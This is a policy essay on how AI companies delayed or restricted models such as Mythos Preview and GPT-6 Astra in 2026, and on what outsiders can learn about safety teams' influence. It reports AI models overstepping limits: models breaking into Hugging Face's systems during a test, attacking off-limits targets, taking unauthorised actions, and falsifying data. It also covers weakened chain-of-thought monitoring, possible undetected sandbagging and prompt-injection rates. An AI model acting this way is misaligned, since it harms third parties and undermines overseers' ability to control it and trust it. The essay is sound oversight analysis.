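Changes to a model generally leave better evidence than delays. Anyone with the right access can send Opus 4 the same request with and without its classifiers and compare the answers. A similar comparison isn't possible for the July 2025 delay of gpt-oss, because nobody can observe when OpenAI would have released the model without the extra tests.

Changes made during training are harder for outsiders to see. The public knows that Anthropic forgot a dataset and then corrected the problem only because Anthropic disclosed it. Even a well-documented change can have little effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut.

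Whether a delay or a safeguard costs the company more depends mainly on how long the altered product stays on sale. A delay causes a one-time loss of profit for those days, plus the loss of any customers who go to a rival. A safeguard reduces profit a little every day because it uses computing and staff time and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. If a filter reduced a model's daily profit by 2%, it would take 700 days to cost as much as a 14-day delay. Few leading models last that long, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4. For a single paid model in a close race, even a short delay is therefore probably more expensive than a filter.

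However, a company that keeps the filter on each successor keeps paying for it. A delay can also cost little. The gpt-oss delay probably did, because the models were free to download and three more weeks cost OpenAI few direct sales. Dropping a feature can cost more than either, because the company loses all the revenue the feature would have earned while it is off the market.

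## Models held back for their hacking ability in 2026

The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 could block questions about biological weapons without disrupting most customers' work. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because a programmer trying to repair a flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it both have to find it first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. In August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September with the model's strongest hacking abilities switched off for most users. Both companies gave hacking ability as the reason, but only OpenAI was applying a threshold it had set in writing beforehand.

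### Mythos Preview and its fifty partners

Anthropic wrote in the system card it published on 7 April that early signs during training had worried it enough to arrange a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use the model widely, which it had never done before. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February.

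In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help both defenders and attackers, so it gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

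The standard tests add little to this argument. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, the model solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. A perfect score mostly shows that a test has become too easy, so it doesn't measure how much better a model is than the last one.

The flaws found in real software are much better evidence. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of zero-days. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Both figures come from Anthropic, but the partners were searching their own code and had good reason to check that the flaws were real. On launch day, Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction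 sounded necessary.

Anthropic first gave access to roughly 50 partners, then extended it to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. This approach is consistent with wanting to give defenders a head start.

### A limit outside the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not require the restriction. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low in each case, although it put the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models. None of these categories covers people using a model to break into computers, so Anthropic's safety staff had no threshold in the policy to cite for their most alarming finding.

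According to Anthropic, its policy has subject experts write up their findings and colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final determination of how the new model changes the company's published assessment of risk. But the restriction didn't depend on that determination, and Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" on it. Its Frontier Red Team ran hacking tests, so an internal safety team supplied at least some of the evidence. It isn't known whether that team recommended the restriction or could have insisted on it.

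*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes a separate criticism, accusing Anthropic of failing to publish its discussion of the model's risks when the policy required it. Publishing the discussion on time would not have changed who got the model.

The safety concern that limited Mythos Preview's release is well documented, because Anthropic disclosed the model's hacking ability, the findings and the restriction on the same day. The safety team's role in the decision is only partly documented.

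### Safety, price and computing power

Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep the number of users small. It charged partners $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. These prices suggest the model was expensive to run, and if Anthropic was short of computing power, it might have had to limit access anyway.

Anthropic's June release partly tests whether a shortage of computers explains why it restricts some models. Anthropic released one model in two forms and described both in a joint system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Since the underlying model is the same, the two should cost about the same to run. If Anthropic had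 enough computers to offer Fable 5 to everyone, a shortage can't explain why it restricted Mythos 5.

This doesn't settle what happened in April, because Anthropic could have acquired more computing power or made its model cheaper to run by June. But it fits the company's explanation in May that better safeguards would make a wide release possible. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the June release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The remark is evidence of the company's caution but not of a safety team's influence, because Penn works in product management.

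### Model 2

In a mid-August risk report, a few days after OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, which it called Model 2, and had no current plans to release it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The timing and the higher estimate do not by themselves show that Anthropic was holding the model back because it considered it too dangerous.

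According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. Employees were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic attributed the higher risk estimate to recent cybersecurity incidents. It also said that Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Claude Opus 4.6, so the commercial case for launching Model 2 may have been weak.

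Heavy internal use doesn't prove that a model is safe to release, since Anthropic's employees had also used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company restricted it. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Still, nobody has identified a launch that a safety concern stopped, so Model 2 shouldn't be listed as a delayed release.

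### The government's request over GPT-5.6

In 2026, OpenAI also released a model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, but The Information reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the federal government had requested the limited preview. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a more general release a couple of weeks later.

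Altman also told employees that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to one of The Information's two unnamed sources. That sounds as if OpenAI was trying to satisfy an official so that it could launch. The government's security concerns changed the release, but this is only partly documented because the public knows of the request only through a leaked account of what Altman said. The episode is no evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could have limited the release themselves.

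The decision to delay Astra seems to have come from OpenAI itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the planned delay. That same week, however, the administration was briefing companies on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra. An official could have privately asked for further limits.

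The US government also influenced who could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing after working for several weeks with its partners, software maintainers and the US government, and later withdrew Mythos and Fable to comply with export controls. The expansion looks more like a joint effort, though it isn't clear how much say each party had.

### Astra from August to September

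OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved in the breach. The second reason was Astra's results on hacking tests, which came in during the first week of August.

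| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Effect on Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its training systems | Possible, because some of the training was Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Delayed parts of the release, by OpenAI's account |
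| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold | None from the disclosure itself |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | None apparent, because the run was for future versions |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for testers | Limited what most users would get |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow | Release |

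OpenAI acted quickly once it had the results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It did not establish that the model had reached Critical until September. OpenAI therefore accepted some disadvantage before it was sure that its framework required it to.

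The large training run that OpenAI held back matters least to Astra's customers, because OpenAI described it as training for future versions of Astra. The two-week pause did cover some of Astra's own training, but it resulted from the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its programme of vetted access for security work. ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers were to get the model "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Subscribers complained, and within hours Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" and promised to widen access quickly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The remarks TechRadar quotes give no safety reason for the wait, which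 may have been due to ordinary launch trouble.

### Whether OpenAI missed a date

The length of the safety delay is not publicly known. Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release, but OpenAI had not announced a launch date from which to measure a delay, and Axios described the timing as unclear on 7 August. The White House official's remark about "plans to delay the release" suggests that OpenAI had some internal target, but nobody has published it.

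The actual delay could be shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI was still testing the model in early August and may have had weeks of product work left. It could also be longer if the earlier pause had already set Astra back. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's protections. This detailed statement from the time links a specific concern to a specific change, so the claim that safety concerns delayed Astra is well documented, although the length of the delay is unknown.

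### How strong the evidence for Critical was

A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, and in one case observed it recalling a different flaw from the one it had been given. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

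The most persuasive evidence came from tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

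The security firm Irregular reported slightly less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

It is unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. To launch in August, OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results and rated the model High, as it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol. It took the stricter view, even though this meant more safeguards and a longer delay.

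### What the month bought

OpenAI published several comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed hacking requests worded to trick a model | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went for an off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in outside material at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
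| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

These improvements are large, but they don't measure what OpenAI achieved in August, because the company compared its new model with an older one, as it had with GPT-4. A comparison of Astra on 7 August with Astra on 3 September would be more useful. OpenAI credited the better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to pre-training, and those changes must have come before the delay.

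The refusal figures also somewhat overstate Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was bound to do badly because OpenAI used attacks written to defeat its earlier models. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a program not used in Astra's training. It also ran the test without the filters used in normal operation, so the 8.5% figure does not measure how often such requests would succeed for customers.

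OpenAI designed the test with off-limits targets in response to the Hugging Face breach. It took the hardest tasks from the kind of evaluation that had led to the breach and added a second, easier target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the off-limits target in 56% of runs according to the September announcement, or 55.4% according to the system card. Astra never went after it. It solved the assigned task in 1.3% of runs and usually failed honestly.

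OpenAI cautioned that a zero on this test, which uses only two planted targets, doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit. The UK AI Security Institute supported that caution with results from simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not yet say how far that explained its behaviour.

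The clearest results of the month were the controls OpenAI put around the model. It isolated its test environments more strictly, encrypted saved copies of Astra and required the model to pass an alignment test before wide internal use. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools inside the company, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. At launch, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers, which can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without permission.

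The limits on hacking left Astra's skill intact but greatly restricted most customers' use of it. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration that a flaw could be exploited. For vetted users of Daybreak Blue, the programme's more permissive setting, it completed 92%.

Outside testers got surprisingly little of the extra time. Apollo Research had a nearly final version for three days, but only two of those days included fast access that let it read the model's reasoning. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because its testing was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. The UK institute also had limited time and couldn't finish its planned work on how well monitors would catch Astra during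 long tasks. Giving these groups two more weeks would probably have been more useful than extending OpenAI's own tests by the same amount.

### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra did worse in one area, the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and Astra's is shorter and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors also have less to read when a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning. The UK institute found that Astra could do this with mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

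Monitors that also see the model's actions did much better. In several tests, they caught all or nearly all of the misbehaviour that OpenAI had told Astra to attempt. But the company's everyday system sometimes failed to treat a serious case as urgent. OpenAI also wrote that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly trying to do badly on a test. It had seen Astra do this only when instructed to. Even so, the admission weakens the card's reassuring findings about what Astra can't do, including the finding that it falls short of High for speeding up AI research.

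OpenAI listed the decline among the seven most important points in its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day. It argued that it could still launch Astra because the model misbehaves less often, so there is less for a monitor to catch. This argument is reasonable, but part of the evidence for better behaviour comes from reading the model's reasoning, which has become less informative.

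The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for how easily people can monitor a model. A safety researcher at OpenAI who thought the decline in monitorability should stop the launch therefore had a serious finding that broke no written rule, much like one at Anthropic who worried about hacking in April. OpenAI said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned, but it didn't say where the limit was.

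### Who decided on Astra

OpenAI's system card describes the release decision in one sentence. An internal staff report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's "recommendation" and the leadership's "determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The wording matches the company's written procedure, in which the group advises and the leadership decides.

It also suggests that the group supported the launch, which would mean that no one overrode the group. But OpenAI did not publish the recommendation or any conditions or disagreements. OpenAI is just as vague about 7 August, when test results and expert assessments "led us to conclude" that Astra might be Critical. The framework's rules about Critical models clearly mattered, since the company cited them as it slowed down. It is unknown whether the advisory group demanded the slowdown or an executive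 acted first and informed the group later.

While Astra was on hold, OpenAI also announced that it would change those rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. In its own post, OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said the new version would bring together safeguards for training and release.

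OpenAI had a good reason to rewrite its framework, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test and the framework mostly covers release decisions. The timing still invites suspicion, since Astra was just reaching the framework's limits. But OpenAI approved Astra under the existing framework, so it did not loosen the rules to release it. Whether the new version gives safety staff more or less power will depend on its text.

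Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by then. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Axios did not report that any of them left because of Astra, but their departures make it harder to credit the delay to strong safety leadership.

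Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, employees had some influence over the decision because OpenAI would have struggled to replace them, although the framework does not mention this influence.

### Pauses in training

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Her approval carries some weight because she had sharply criticised Altman's candour about safety reviews. By her standard, the length of the pause matters less than whether OpenAI met its new security requirements before restarting the work,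 which the company says it did.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He also thought the companies had not yet used the time for serious preventative controls.

Anthropic had by then disclosed its own pause. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK government hacking test. In mid-August, when some of its training may well have been on hold, the company had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, which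 must have slowed some of its products, though it didn't say which.

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it was still temporarily holding back some smaller experimental training runs. The company released Astra two days later, so this was a halt to development rather than a release delay.

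## What outsiders can see of release decisions

Most of what the public knows about the pauses of 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that paused. They decided which pauses to announce, when, and how much to say. Outsiders have relied on companies' disclosures in much the same way for nearly every case since GPT-2, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often safety teams get what they ask for.

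### Which decisions become public

A company has good reason to publicise restraint that makes it look responsible, especially if the restraint also makes its product look powerful. *The Deferral Trap* notes that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Companies do not publish documents of that length about minor features that reviewers rejected.

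Failures become public in other ways. An employee is more likely to call a reporter about a warning that leaders ignored than about one they accepted, and families sue over products that were released. Court evidence also covers some companies better than others. OpenAI's current and former leaders testified about safety reviews in 2026 because a very rich rival had sued the company, but Anthropic and Google seem to have faced no comparable trial about their release reviews.

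Outsiders are most likely to miss cases in which a safety team persuaded a company to change a release early on. If a tester convinces engineers to drop a feature the company never announced, the release has changed, but no outsider will hear of it. Engineers who already know what the testers will refuse may not build the feature, in which case there is no objection to record.

Companies sometimes have evidence of their internal decisions removed from outside reports. METR (2025) reviewed the tests OpenAI had run on its open-weight gpt-oss models and recommended clearer criteria for the Preparedness thresholds. METR described OpenAI's follow-up by referring to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential and asked METR to delete the reference. METR did so and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. The deleted passage may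 have reflected well on OpenAI, since it was about the company's response to advice.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a safety team that raises 20 serious objections to launches over five years.

| What happened to the objections | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agreed, and the company announced the delay | 3 | 3 |
| Leaders agreed, and nobody outside heard of it | 15 | 0 |
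| Leaders overruled the team, and someone leaked it | 1 | 1 |
| Leaders overruled the team, and nobody outside heard of it | 1 | 16 |
| Share of objections that changed a launch | 90% | 15% |

A newspaper archive would contain four stories about each company, three about delays and one about a scandal. A reader who counted them would conclude that both companies' safety teams won 75% of their disputes. The true rate is somewhat higher for the strong team and far lower for the weak one.

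At the company with the strong team, one of two overruled objections leaked, compared with one of 17 at the other. If outsiders knew that about half of such disputes leak, they could infer from a single leak that there had been very few. But a single leak is also compatible with a great many disputes if employees are afraid to talk. Any guess about a team's power therefore depends heavily on how free its members are to speak.

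Published test results don't fill this gap, because they come from models the company has already decided to release. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this point about the Claude 4 system card, which describes how Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model and used the results to guide its training. If a company keeps training until a version passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model will have good scores whether or not staff had to fight for the extra training.

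Companies also publish bad results, but not always prominently. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that, beneath a reassuring headline, the card reported several declines in safety, including weaker resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material. It found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

### Delays as costly signals

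Some cases are still more informative than others, because some delays are expensive. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET brief for policymakers who have to judge what companies and governments intend. Every AI company says it cares about safety, and outsiders know it would say so even if it didn't. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek, describes the general problem, which is that people can't convincingly reveal what they privately know or intend if others can see that they have a motive to misstate it. A delay is credible evidence that a company cares about safety if a company that didn't care would not have accepted the expense.

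The brief distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- **Sunk costs** are those a company pays at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with a commitment to keep verifying a system for as long as it is in use.
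- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the company can recover them over time. Research on making models easier to interpret might eventually pay for itself through better products.

The brief treats GPT-4's system card as a costly signal of OpenAI's commitment to building safe systems, but argues that the signal largely failed because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. Its example of restraint is Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back until another company had released something similar. Anthropic thereby gave up future revenue, which the brief classes as an installment cost.

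Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief criticising the company came out in October 2023. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about the brief a few weeks before she voted to fire him.

The theory applies only if outsiders can estimate what a company gave up. That is difficult for both models because neither company has disclosed how much sooner it could have launched. It is also hard to estimate what a company stands to lose by making a promise. Anthropic made a public commitment to pause, then rewrote the policy in February 2026. It lost some goodwill but kept its customers.

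Even a clearly expensive delay is evidence about the company, not about its safety team.

### Whether restraint sells

In 2026 Altman dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as marketing that played on fear. Soon afterwards OpenAI similarly restricted one of its own models, and in September it limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to vetted users.

Publicity can make it hard for outsiders to tell why a company delayed a release. Suppose a delay costs a company $50 million in lost sales and earns it publicity worth $10 million. A company that cares only about profit will launch on time, so one that waits must value avoiding the harm at $40 million or more. If the publicity is worth $60 million, a company that cares only about profit will also wait, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that cares about avoiding harm.

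OpenAI's change of practice is some evidence against Altman's charge. If OpenAI had believed the restriction was only for publicity, it would have had little reason to turn away paying customers, unless it had seen that the publicity worked. OpenAI may also have been responding to its own test results, which would mean that Anthropic was right about the danger, regardless of what it gained by warning about it. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found are real even if Anthropic wanted publicity.

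Timing helps a little in separating the motives. Anthropic announced the limits on Mythos Preview together with the model's abilities, so it received publicity at once. In 2022 it told the public nothing about the Claude model it was holding back. It could expect some credit later, and some people close to the company knew of its thinking, but it could hardly have counted on publicity from a model most people had never heard of. The 2022 case is therefore better evidence of motive on this point, although it is much less well documented.

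Signals also become less informative with repeated use. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how the signal's meaning changes once bad incentives set in. By that reasoning, the first restricted release of a hacking model probably told outsiders more than the fifth will, because every company now knows how the press responds to such releases.

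### What insiders may say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Vox reported that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused, and that the agreement forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

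Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. So if few of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 complained about its release reviews at the time, that is only weak evidence that the reviews went well. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

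Former employees can now say that a launch was reckless. Outsiders would need the review containing that conclusion, but former employees still have a duty of confidentiality and may not be free to quote it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The law protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law, and they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not list newspapers among the protected recipients. The law would probably cover a tester who reported that leaders had ignored the company's published safety framework, but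 probably not one who objected to Bard's scuba-diving advice.

In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025, proposed wider protection than California's, including for contractors.

Mandatory reports have a similar limitation. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, so a model that reviewers stopped would not trigger one. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the risks from internal use, but the law exempts those confidential submissions from public records requests.

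The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a record of the decision. Signatories have to explain to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The public gets at most a summary of that explanation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to face fairly tight restrictions on what they could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced parts of its contracts, which required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and made anything they learned from an unreleased model confidential. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

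Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto a report, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

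OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower agreements. It can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask the evaluators to delay publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Particular limits |
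|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Works within one selected run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
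| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If the company declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that it declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

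Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the group's six-week stay is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which would otherwise hear mostly from executives.

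Several safety researchers felt that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are serious gaps for anyone studying release decisions, because a tester whose warning had no effect might well mention it in a chat channel but would probably hesitate to repeat it to an outsider once the company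 knew about the contact.

METR produced its first results at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

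The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

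METR has published criticism before. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

None of these agreements clearly covers who approves a launch. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce may read safety case documentation, which could show how OpenAI justified a release, but not necessarily who argued against it. METR's mandate at Anthropic covers the company's safety practices and is broad enough to include release decisions, though METR's November reports were about the pace of research. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every three months, and its three priorities are agent monitoring, security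 controls and alignment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. But an evaluator could study OpenAI's training runs thoroughly and still not learn whether the Safety Advisory Group had asked for another month before a launch.

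Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify and the science is still very young. This is a strong objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe, but it applies much less to asking whether a reviewer recommended a delay on a certain day and what the chief executive answered, because ordinary company records could establish both.

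### Records of a team's power

The most useful record would be the safety team's recommendation, dated before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. Leadership's written response would show whether it accepted the advice, rejected it or never received it. Outsiders would also need the launch dates planned before and after the recommendation, and a list of other unfinished work, to tell whether a delay was due to safety concerns or to another problem such as slow servers.

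OpenAI has published an account of the outside advice it received on gpt-oss, and it could do the same for advice from its Safety Advisory Group. Launch plans are commercially sensitive, and reviewers might write less candidly if they expected publication. But a company could wait a year before publishing, or let an embedded evaluator read the recommendations and report only how many of them leaders had accepted.

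The log would have to include objections that the team withdrew or settled informally. Otherwise, a team that had learned to object only when it expected to win would log few objections and win most of them.
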